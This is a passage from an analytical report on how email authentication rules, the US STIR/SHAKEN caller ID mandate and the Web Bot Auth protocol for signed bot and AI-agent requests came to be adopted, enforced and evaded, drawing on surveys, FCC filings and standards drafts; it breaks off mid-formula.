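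Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether any of these laws has made networks filter more. The latest country figures from Wang and colleagues don't help, because their table of outbound SAV covers only the 20 countries with the most tested address blocks, and these three countries are not among them.

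## Email authentication and the mailbox providers that enforce it

The sender of an email, like the sender of an internet packet, fills in the return address and can falsify it. But a receiving mail server can test each message before accepting it, and since 2024 the largest mailbox providers have rejected mail from high-volume senders who fail the tests.

### How a receiver checks one message

Suppose a shop that owns the domain example.com emails an invoice to a customer at Gmail. The message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the first, the envelope address, between themselves. The customer normally sees only the second, in the "From" line. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe three checks that a receiver such as Gmail can run:

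1. For SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the shop publishes a list in the DNS of the servers allowed to send its mail. Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on it. Mail servers complete a handshake first, so the server's address is normally genuine.
2. For DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server adds a digital signature that covers the body of the message and some headers, including the "From" line. Gmail fetches the shop's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature.
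3. For DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), Gmail checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the "From" line. One match is enough. If there is none, Gmail looks up the policy the shop has published, which can be "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat as spam) or "reject".

Suppose a fraudster who owns example.net sends the customer a fake invoice with billing@example.com in the "From" line. The fraudster puts example.net in the envelope and signs the message with example.net's key. SPF and DKIM both pass because they are set up correctly for example.net. DMARC fails because the domain they verified doesn't match example.com. If the shop's policy is "none", it has asked Gmail to do nothing when DMARC fails, and the fake invoice may well arrive.

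### The voluntary years

In the earlier surveys collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), the share of the million most popular domains with an SPF record rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 49.2% by 2018, and the share with a DMARC record rose from 0.5% to 5.1%. Most early DMARC records did little. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found DMARC on 4.6% of the top million in October 2017, and about three-quarters of those domains had the policy "none". Less popular domains were further behind. In a scan of 251 million domains, the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found DMARC on about 3%, half of them with "none".

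The adoption condition might lead us to expect faster uptake than this, because a strict DMARC policy protects the domain owner from impersonation, while outbound SAV mainly protects strangers. But a strict policy is also risky. Many companies have outside firms send their newsletters or bills, and if the owner forgets to authorise one of them, receivers may discard its mail. Owners who did nothing faced no penalty, because receivers kept accepting unauthenticated mail. Receivers could hardly refuse it while so many legitimate senders had not set up the checks.

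US federal agencies moved much faster because a 2017 government directive required them to set up all three systems and reach a DMARC policy of "reject" within a year. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC adoption among them rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record, so the government could check compliance without testing from inside each agency.

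### The rules for bulk senders

In 2022, Google started requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. The same announcement set stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar ones.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all mail from the same main domain, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its mail between subdomains. A sender that reaches the threshold once is a bulk sender permanently.

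Google's *Email sender guidelines* require bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, with a "From" line that matches the domain in at least one of them. Bulk senders also need a DMARC record, though its policy can be "none", and must offer one-click unsubscription from marketing mail. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. All senders must keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%.

Google introduced the penalties gradually. At first it returned temporary errors on a small portion of failing messages, with codes identifying the problem. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* quotes Google's plan to begin rejecting messages in April 2024, and Google stepped up enforcement again in November 2025. The penalty for having no DMARC record is milder and not entirely clear. One part of Google's FAQ mentions only that these senders lose help with delivery problems, while another lists an error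 code for slowing down their mail. The FAQ lists permanent rejection codes for failing SPF or DKIM, but none for a missing DMARC record.

Microsoft applied similar rules to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, from May 5, 2025, also with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day. Microsoft told mail administrators in a notice that failing messages would go to the junk folder and that rejection would follow "shortly", but BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejection began on the first day. The notice may reflect an earlier plan, since Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft as saying it had decided on rejection to avoid confusion about why a message was in the junk folder.

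### What senders did in response

Google has credited its rules with a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. It also counted 50% more bulk senders following best practice. These figures come from *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells email authentication. If the 65% and the 265 billion use the same baseline, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still reached Gmail that year. There was no control group, but the fall was large and Google could count the messages directly, so the rules very probably caused much of it.

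The effect on published DMARC policies is easier for outsiders to check. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* analysed daily DNS data for the million most popular domains and found a visible step in DMARC adoption after the 2024 rules. But the rules don't explain all the growth. DMARC Report, a trade site, counted 523,921 domains with valid records in 2023 and 937,931 in early 2026, so more than half of the 2026 total predates the rules.

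The table compares surveys of popular domains, the latest of which is from Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. Chenard runs an email authentication company and Berezin works for a marketing firm, but both used public DNS records.

| Survey | Domains | With a DMARC record | Share of those records asking for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
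| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, October 2017 | Top million | 4.6% | About a quarter |
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 49% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | About 46% | 46.9% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | Top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

The last column mixes different definitions. Länge and colleagues count a domain as unprotected if a fraudster can still forge its subdomains, which lowers their figure compared with Chenard's. Berezin includes less popular domains and counts only policies that apply to all failing messages. By any of these definitions, well under half of popular domains have a DMARC policy that asks receivers to act on forgeries.

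Many domain owners did only the minimum the rules required. The most common record in Berezin's data, published verbatim by 58,064 domains, contains only the version label and the policy "none". It gives no address for reports of failed checks, which owners could use to find forgotten senders and prepare for a stricter policy. Spam Resource (2024), which tracks ten million domains, also reported that many newcomers published "none" with no apparent interest in protecting their domains.

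"None" is a reasonable first DMARC policy, and Länge and colleagues recommend it for finding mistakes, as long as the domain owner collects reports. Between April and December 2025, they followed 19,625 domains that began that way. By December, only about 11% had moved to a protective policy with reporting. Over the same period, the share of the top 100,000 domains with any DMARC record rose by only 2.8 percentage points, although Microsoft's rules took effect in May.

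Berezin correctly concludes that the 2024 rules failed to move domain owners from publishing a policy to enforcing one, but the rules did not require them to enforce one. A bulk sender with the policy "none" still has to authenticate its own mail, so Gmail can tell which messages really come from it. This makes the shop's genuine invoices easier to recognise, even if the shop has not asked receivers to stop the fake ones.

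### Spammers can authenticate too

A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like the shop's, such as example-billing.com, can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it and pass every check. The checks establish only which domain sent a message, so they don't protect a customer who doesn't notice the difference. This is one reason Google also limits spam complaints. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, the 0.3% limit is 15 complaints a day.

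Authentication makes such a limit more useful, because Gmail can count complaints against a domain that the sender can't easily forge. A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and register another, but the new domain won't have a good record. Google advises new senders to increase their volume slowly, and warns that a sudden jump can lead to limits on their mail or damage their reputation.

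Ten months after the rules took effect, fake invoices, false celebrity endorsements and extortion messages were still common in Gmail (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, but Wen, a Google product manager, attributes the fall to new security features, especially AI models that detect spam, and doesn't mention the sender rules.

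### Forwarding and mailing lists

The checks can also fail for legitimate mail. Suppose the customer's old university address forwards the shop's invoice to Gmail. The university's server isn't on the shop's list, so SPF can fail. The DKIM signature survives if the university doesn't change the message, but a mailing list often adds a footer or changes the subject line, which breaks the signature. If the author's domain has the policy "reject", receivers may then throw away a legitimate post. The IETF warned in 2016 that strict policies cause problems for many mailing lists.

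Many lists now put their own address in the "From" line so that the message passes authentication as mail from the list. Google doesn't require forwarded and mailing-list messages to have a matching "From" line.

The IETF made DMARC a formal standard in 2026. SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* explains that the specification had previously been only "informational". According to *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters*, the standard forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because the sending domain's policy is "reject". If they have no other grounds for rejecting it, they should quarantine it. The standard also advises domains that people use for general correspondence not to publish "reject" at all.

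Earlier in the year, Länge and colleagues had recommended that every domain owner aim for "reject", and they note that Microsoft recommends it too. Under the new standard, an owner who stops at "quarantine" may be following good advice, so surveys that count only "reject" as success are too strict.

### Small mail servers and large receivers

In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive email ran their own mail server. By July 2026 the figure was 22.4%, according to Berezin, while Google and Microsoft together handled incoming mail for 38.6%. The shift began well before the bulk-sender rules, so the rules can't be its main cause. An earlier study that Berezin discusses found that the two companies already had a combined share of about 24% in November 2019.

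The two companies have a smaller share in broader samples. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) puts their share at 21.6% of the domains with mail service in a sample of 30 million DNS zones. Toorop, in *Who is "really" running email?*, cites a study of five European country domains where a local provider always led. But these surveys count domains, so gmail.com counts once however many people use it. Wen gives Gmail more than 2.5 billion users, and few businesses that sell to the public can do without those users.

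People who run their own mail servers complain that the large receivers treat their mail with suspicion. Sean Kamath, who hosts mail for family members, wrote in reply to Berezin's article that Google usually marked the mail as spam and that Hotmail claimed the server was on a blocklist. Berezin advised filling in Microsoft's form for removal from the list, but warned that Microsoft sometimes doesn't reply.

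Senders who authenticate their mail correctly can lose some of it as well. For *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic (2026) sent 109,649 identical, correctly authenticated messages to accounts at Google and Microsoft over four months. Google's checks caused no problems. At Microsoft, 8–9% of messages failed the DKIM check with a temporary error when the sender used a 2,048-bit key, the size Google recommends, and kept it in Amazon's DNS service. With Cloudflare's DNS service, the rate was 0.1–0.2%. Shorter, less secure keys produced no errors.

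The researchers blame Microsoft for handling long DNS answers badly. As direct evidence, they cite a Microsoft DNS server that doesn't support the extension for long answers. But that server handles queries about Microsoft's own domains and may not be involved in fetching senders' keys. The pattern of errors still suggests that the length of the answers is the problem. A sender can work around it only by changing its DNS service or using a weaker key.

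The receivers reply that they ask for little. Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, calls the requirements "basic email hygiene" and says that many bulk senders already met most of them. Kumaran adds in GASA's *Google's Latest Gmail Updates Aim to Enhance Email Security and Combat Scams* that senders who comply should reach their readers more effectively and face less risk of impersonation.

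This is a good defence of the authentication rules, especially since small senders need only SPF or DKIM. But it doesn't address Kamath's complaint that the receivers distrust his server and offer no reliable way to appeal. Google's FAQ mentions help with delivery problems only for bulk senders who meet all the requirements.

### Why receivers could enforce the rules

A mailbox provider can check every message as it arrives, using the message itself and a few DNS lookups. If a domain doesn't authenticate its mail, the provider can refuse that mail and accept the rest. A network that receives packets can't single out the networks that don't use SAV in this way.

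The provider also gains from refusing mail that fails the checks, because its own users see less fraud and senders do most of the work of setting the checks up. For a sender, rejection by Gmail is a large and immediate penalty. This penalty is the term *p* in the adoption condition, and for SAV it is close to zero.

Refusing mail is still risky for a provider, because its users also lose messages they want. A small provider that rejected unauthenticated mail on its own would probably annoy its customers without changing how anyone sends mail. Google could take the risk because bulk senders need to reach Gmail's users, and it kept the risk small by at first returning temporary errors for only a fraction of the failing messages.

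## Caller ID authentication and the laws that require it

US phone companies authenticate callers' numbers because a law Congress passed in 2019 requires it, whereas Google and Microsoft made bulk senders authenticate their email without any law. More than five years after the law's main deadline, about 45% of calls in the best available data still arrive without a signature, and many illegal calls are signed.

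### How callers forge a number

The number shown on a ringing phone comes from a field in the message that sets up the call. A caller using internet telephony can often choose what goes in this field, so a fraudster can make a call appear to come from a bank's number.

Some callers have good reasons to show a number other than the one they are calling from. A business, for example, may want its main number to appear whichever line an employee uses. US law therefore bans misleading caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, as the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025) explains. Forged numbers are harder to filter than forged packets because a mismatch between the number and the line doesn't prove that the caller is doing anything wrong.

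### One call through STIR/SHAKEN

The US system, STIR/SHAKEN, takes its name from two sets of technical standards. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how it works. Suppose a clinic calls a patient:

1. The clinic's phone company decides how confident it is that the clinic may use the number on display, and chooses level A, B or C.
2. It puts the number, the level and its own name in a small digital token, signs the token, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
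3. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the token on.
4. The patient's phone company fetches the signer's public key and verifies the signature. It can then use the result, along with other clues, to decide whether to label or block the call.

| Level | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
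| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not, as with a call arriving from abroad | No |

To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. It can hire another firm to sign its calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate, so that it remains accountable.

The STIR/SHAKEN check is weaker than its counterpart in email. Gmail compares a message with records published by the domain's owner, but STIR/SHAKEN doesn't involve the holder of the phone number. If a fraudster's phone company gives an A-level attestation to a call showing a bank's number, the signature passes the check because the company did sign the call. *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, a 2023 academic paper, points out that the attestation level depends entirely on the phone company's word.

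### The TRACED Act and its exceptions

The TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based phone networks by June 30, 2021. It let the FCC give some companies more time if they ran a programme to limit illegal robocalls (automated or prerecorded calls). Companies with 100,000 or fewer lines at first had until June 30, 2023. The FCC later brought the date forward by a year for small companies that don't own the connections to their customers, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls.

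By May 2026 two hardship extensions remained. The first covers companies that can't obtain the credentials to sign calls. The FCC proposed to end it after reviewing claims from 338 companies, 272 of which had given a reason that belongs to a different exemption. The second extension covers small satellite companies, and only nine had claimed it. Resellers that don't control any network equipment are also exempt.

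A much larger exception covers older phone networks. The signature travels in a type of message that only internet-based networks use, so a call loses it if any part of the route runs over older equipment. As an invented example, suppose a call passes between companies three times and each connection has an 80% chance of being internet-based. The signature would then arrive about 51% of the time, even if every caller's phone company signed its calls.

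In April 2025 the FCC proposed to close this gap by requiring phone companies to authenticate calls on older networks too, by a date still to be set (TLP, *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID*, 2025). *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes one approach, which is to send the token over the internet while the call itself crosses the older network. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) made older networks easier to retire by declaring that its approval to shut one down overrides state rules that would keep it running. In May 2026 it still listed the authentication proposal as pending.

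The May 2026 proposal would also forbid companies from deliberately sending calls over older equipment when they have an alternative. Most companies would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over an internet connection, except emergency and other public safety calls. They couldn't apply this rule to calls from older networks without cutting off legitimate callers. The FCC asks whether the blocking rule would lead dishonest companies to connect only through older equipment.

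### How many calls arrive signed

The share of calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus, a company that sells call authentication software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it. The FCC relies on TransNexus for this figure. TransNexus blamed the fall at least partly on calls passing through older networks, and some business groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately use such routes to remove the signature.

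The share has since recovered to 54.8%, the highest so far, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Calls with an A attestation made up 33.8% of the total, those with a B 5.7% and those with a C 8.0%. These add up to 47.5% rather than 54.8%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. TNS (2026), which sells robocall protection, reports that 85% of calls between seven of the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. TNS attributes the gap to small carriers replacing older equipment more slowly. The law therefore seems to have worked well where carriers had the equipment to comply.

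### Why illegal calls carry signatures

In 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, had them display the number of a local political figure he had no connection to. The phone company Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of these calls an A-level attestation. The FCC found that Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that it had the right to use the numbers.

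Lingo's mistake was common. TNS gave the FCC data from the first half of 2025 in which some of the largest carriers had put an A on about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers on 57%. An invalid number can't belong to any customer, so all these signatures were wrong. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that forged the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had an A or a B. That is weaker evidence of false signing, because a company that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number.

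Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A-level attestation. Many of those attestations may have been correct, because a scammer can call from a number obtained legitimately. The FCC (2025) said in December that robocallers were evading authentication by using internet phone companies with access to numbers. The agency tightened the conditions for that access in November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

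Calls signed at lower levels are still more likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus' data for August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But calls with an A are so common that they included about 39% of signed robocalls, calculated from the volumes at each level. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, almost exactly the same share as for all signed calls. A receiving company therefore can't identify the worst signers by how often they give an A.

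The FCC believes companies assign wrong attestation levels mainly because its rules don't specify what they must do to verify a customer's right to a number. The company that signs a call is often not the one that issued the number, so honest companies can disagree about what counts as proof. Numeracle instead stresses that phone companies have a financial incentive to carry more calls. Clearer rules would help with honest mistakes, but a company that profits from illegal calls would still have a reason to sign them falsely.

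The FCC has also proposed that phone companies collect more information about their customers, including a physical address and a government identification number. *shaken/stir* (Bode, 2026) reports that 16 groups oppose the plan on privacy grounds. The plan would make anonymous prepaid phones harder to get, including for people with good reasons to want them.

### Complaints before and after the deadline

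The FCC's report to Congress gives the number of consumer complaints the agency received each year. A single complaint can count in more than one row of the table.

| Subject of complaint | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading caller ID | 53,763 | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 |
| Sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call list | 92,043 | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 |
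| Automated or prerecorded calls and unsolicited faxes | 38,657 | 46,189 | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 |

Complaints about misleading caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, while the other two kinds fell by 25% and 28%. In 2024 the other two rose again, but caller ID complaints kept falling. We would expect this if authentication had made forging numbers less attractive and some callers had switched to real ones.

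The evidence is only suggestive, since people often can't tell whether a number is forged and may have stopped complaining. Phone companies were also adopting other defences over the same period, such as software that blocks suspicious calls.

The total number of robocalls has not fallen in the same way. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025) estimates that Americans received 40.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, about 5% more than a year earlier, although the September figure was down nearly 10%. Robocalls can be legal if the recipient has agreed to them, so the total is a poor measure of fraud. Still, *Robocalls* (2026), an academic study of spam and fraud in international calls, takes it as given that STIR/SHAKEN did not reduce robocall volume, and cites two papers that try to explain why.

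### Tracing calls and cutting off companies

To trace an illegal call, investigators can ask each phone company which company handed it the call, working back to the source. A signature shortens this process because it contains the name of the company that signed the call. ZipDX, a telecoms company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces.

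Phone companies must answer tracing requests within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC banned eight companies that had ignored several requests and gave all other companies two days to stop accepting calls from them, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

The FCC can enforce such a ban through its Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every phone company must describe how it prevents illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls directly only from those listed, so removal cuts a company off from the US phone network. *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (FCC, 2026) reports more than 11,000 entries in July 2026. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC had removed over 1,400 companies since January 2025, about one for every eight still listed.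 These counts don't show how many illegal calls the removals stopped. The FCC also acts against companies for deficient paperwork, and it worries that companies it removes can get back in.

Removal is a more credible penalty than a fine. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the case to the Justice Department in December because Kramer had not paid. Neither agency collected any penalties under the robocall and caller ID law in 2024. The FCC's list of unpaid fines referred to the Justice Department goes back to 2018.

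The industry body that controls the right to sign calls has been more lenient. By May 2026 it had not permanently revoked any company's credentials on its own initiative, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It did revoke some in response to FCC enforcement.

Removing the right companies could be effective. Twenty-five companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in ZipDX's analysis. But consumer advocates told the FCC that other phone companies kept carrying scam calls from one company, SK Teleco, even after many traces had led back to it. Those carriers could see where the calls came from and had a financial reason to keep accepting them.

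### Canada's mandate

Canada's telecoms regulator required STIR/SHAKEN from November 30, 2021, five months after the main US deadline. The two countries share a numbering system and exchange many calls, so each benefits from being able to verify the other's signatures. A US company that brings in a foreign call usually doesn't know the caller and can give the call only a C attestation. The Canadian company that placed the call may know the customer well, but its A attestation helps the person answering in the United States only if the US system recognises the signature.

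In late 2025, ATIS (2025), the industry association that hosts the US governing body, expected fully automated authentication between the two countries to begin around the start of 2026. So even two neighbours with the same technology and similar deadlines needed more than four years to connect their systems. Calls from countries without such a system remain harder to verify, and a national law can't reach the companies that place them.

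### Did the mandate work?

In its first assessment for Congress, the FCC concluded that STIR/SHAKEN was effective at authenticating caller ID, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. Before its next assessment in 2025, the FCC asked whether it should also consider how well the system prevents calls with illegally forged caller ID, or illegal robocalls in general (Mintz, 2025). Whether the mandate looks like a success depends largely on which of these the FCC measures.

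Critics have good grounds for calling caller ID authentication a failure. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) quotes the Act's aim of using the technology to "protect consumers", but consumers still get billions of robocalls. Authentication could never have stopped a scammer who calls from a real number, though, and the FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that it often doesn't show people who is calling.

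Defenders can reply that tracing callers was always part of the Act's purpose, since its full name includes the words "Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence". Lingo's A on the Biden calls gave false assurance about the number, but the signature still helped with tracing because it tied Lingo to the calls. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled.

Signatures make calls quicker to trace, but phone companies' legal duty to answer investigators and the threat of removal probably matter more. If 65% of traced calls carried the originating company's signature, investigators traced the other 35% without one. They could do so because each phone company knows who handed it the call and is legally required to tell them. Networks that forward forged packets have no comparable duty.

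## Signed requests from automated clients under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets bots, including AI agents, sign the requests they send to websites. As with DKIM in email, the receiver checks each signature against a key that the sender publishes on its own domain. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta have begun to sign at least some requests. Whether other agent operators follow depends largely on how differently sites treat agents that have proved their identity and agents that haven't.

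### Older ways for a bot to name itself

Sites have long used robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each bot may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. TollBit, which tracks AI bots for publishers, found that 30% of AI bots' fetches in the last quarter of 2025 violated the site's robots.txt, according to Digiday. The figure was 42% for ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for a user. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only six came with a statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt.

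Robots.txt isn't a reliable guide even for bots that obey it. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals their imitation AI fetchers received were not stated in the site's robots.txt.

A bot gives its name in the User-Agent string, which is easy to forge. Google's Gary Illyes says that imitating Googlebot, the company's search crawler, takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). A count of ChatGPT-User's fetches based on the string alone would therefore include any impostors. An agent built on Chrome's software may also have to send Chrome's string instead of its own name for pages to display properly.

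Two other checks use the visitor's address, which is hard to forge on the web. Some companies publish the address ranges their bots connect from, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot connects from one of Google's. A site can also look up the domain name registered for the visitor's address, then look up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, including one that ends in google.com.

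These checks suit companies with their own addresses. A smaller operator usually rents servers from a cloud company, which may later give the same addresses to someone else. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous holder, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the Web Bot Auth standard.

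### One signed request

Suppose an agent operator owns the domain agent.example and uses its agent to look up a room price at hotel.example. The operator first generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key at a fixed location on agent.example.

The agent uses the private key to sign part of its request. At a minimum, the signature covers the hotel's domain, the location of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time. The agent then adds three headers to the request:

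- *Signature-Agent* gives the location of the keys, here https://agent.example.
- *Signature-Input* lists what the agent signed, the two times, and which key it used.
- *Signature* contains the signature itself.

The hotel's server fetches the public key from agent.example, unless it already has a copy, and verifies the signature. The hotel and the operator need no earlier contact. If the server can't reach agent.example, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than the signature as invalid.

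A signature that covers only the hotel's domain is valid for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Someone who found the price request in a server log could attach its signature to a booking. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The agent can also sign the page's path, the type of request and a digest of the request's contents, which would make the copied signature useless for a booking, but the draft doesn't require any of these.

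If someone steals the private key, the operator can't revoke it. The operator can only remove the public key from its domain and wait for each site's stored copy to expire, which can take up to a day in the draft's example.

### What a valid signature proves

The signature proves that someone with a key published at agent.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. As with email authentication, an operator whose domain gets a bad reputation can register another and start again. The draft doesn't include a way to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

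The signature also doesn't identify the user. The working group's charter excludes authenticating users, and Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, since sites could use them to track people. Cloudflare has promoted signing more than any other company, but its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) still treats the user's identity as an open problem and notes that servers see intermediaries, not the users behind them.

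Sometimes the signature doesn't identify the agent's operator. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service other companies use to run agents, signs its customers' browser traffic with a shared key. A site that blocks this key because one customer's agent misbehaves also blocks the other customers' agents. Amazon plans to give customers separate keys.

A careless server can also attribute a request to the wrong operator. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and the hotel's server stores it without recording where it came from. The attacker then signs a request with this key but gives https://agent.example as the key's location. The server matches the signature to the stored key and attributes the request to agent.example. The real operator can't detect or stop this, because the server never contacts its domain. The draft therefore requires servers to store each key with its location.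 Servers that follow this rule prevent the kind of framing that the banks and the Tor relays suffered through forged packets.

As Meunier and Major write, a receiver who sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". A site that wants only signed agents can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but it first has to decide which unsigned visitors are agents. The charter leaves out that problem, along with bots' intentions and reputations.

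### From the first drafts to a working group

Work on Web Bot Auth began at an IETF side meeting in early 2025. In April, Hoyland of Cloudflare and Hendrickson of Google started a list, *Web Bot Auth use Cases*, of reasons for authenticating bots (Hoyland and Hendrickson, 2025). By May 7, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare had posted a design, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), which built on a February 2024 standard for signing web messages.

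After a session in Madrid that July, some participants had concerns about the scope of the work and whether it was achievable, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication* page. The IETF nevertheless approved a working group in October. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set three milestones:

| Due | Document to send to the IETF's steering group |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | A standard for authenticating bots |
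| April 2026 | A standard for conveying more information about a bot |
| August 2026 | Best practices for running the system |

Early in the group's work, at its meeting in Montréal on November 4, 2025, several experienced participants asked what problem the proposals were meant to solve. The IETF (2025) minutes record that the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to the purpose of the work. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said that perhaps they had "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

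The working group adopted its first document, Meunier and Major's draft, only on September 1, 2026. By then all three milestone dates had passed, and the group had sent nothing to the steering group. The proposal for conveying more information about bots was still an individual's draft in June, and the charter page listed no document for the best practices. Adoption is an early step, since members can still rewrite the text before anyone approves it.

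Companies are using the protocol despite the delay. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in July 2025, three months before the working group existed. DMARC also spread widely before it became a formal standard. But early users have to keep up with changes. The format of the Signature-Agent header has changed since the first drafts, and some deployed agents still send the old format.

### Who signs and who checks

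Besides OpenAI, whose ChatGPT agent was the only signer in the Index, at least three companies now sign some requests.

| Signer | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Every outgoing request |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Browser traffic, with Amazon's key |
| Google-Agent, which browses for users | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Meta's Muse assistant and a Meta search crawler | A small number of requests since about October 12, 2026 |

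Meta hasn't announced that its Muse agent signs requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the signatures on Muse's requests. Muse browses and shops for people from cloud servers and had not previously identified itself, so the signatures identify it to sites for the first time rather than adding stronger proof of a name they already knew.

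Content delivery companies, which stand between a site and its visitors, do most of the checking. Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, and in August 2025 it added a category for agents that individual users direct, which its *The age of agents* calls "signed agents". Akamai verifies signatures on its own servers and lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the bot. DataDome checks Meta's signatures, and Rijo lists the hosting company Vercel and the shopping platform Shopify among the protocol's supporters. Visa and Mastercard have built systems for payments by agents on the same foundation.

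Nobody seems to have published the share of agents' requests that are signed. Known Agents' *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (2025) reported that "many" AI agents were adopting the protocol after a push by Cloudflare, but an agent can adopt it and still sign few of its requests. Segura saw so few signed requests from Meta that he thinks sites still need other ways to detect its agents. Google advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and DNS lookups, with signatures as a supplement.

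Web Bot Auth resembles email authentication when it was voluntary. Sites can't refuse unsigned agents without turning away many they want, so operators have little reason to sign their requests.

### When signing pays

An operator that signs gains access to sites that refuse unsigned agents, and loses access to sites that refuse any agent they can name. Let *s* be the share of sites that refuse the agent if it doesn't sign, and *r* the share that refuse it if it does. If access to every site would be worth *V* a year and signing costs *c*, access is worth (1 − *s*)*V* without signing and (1 − *r*)*V* − *c* with it. Signing pays if

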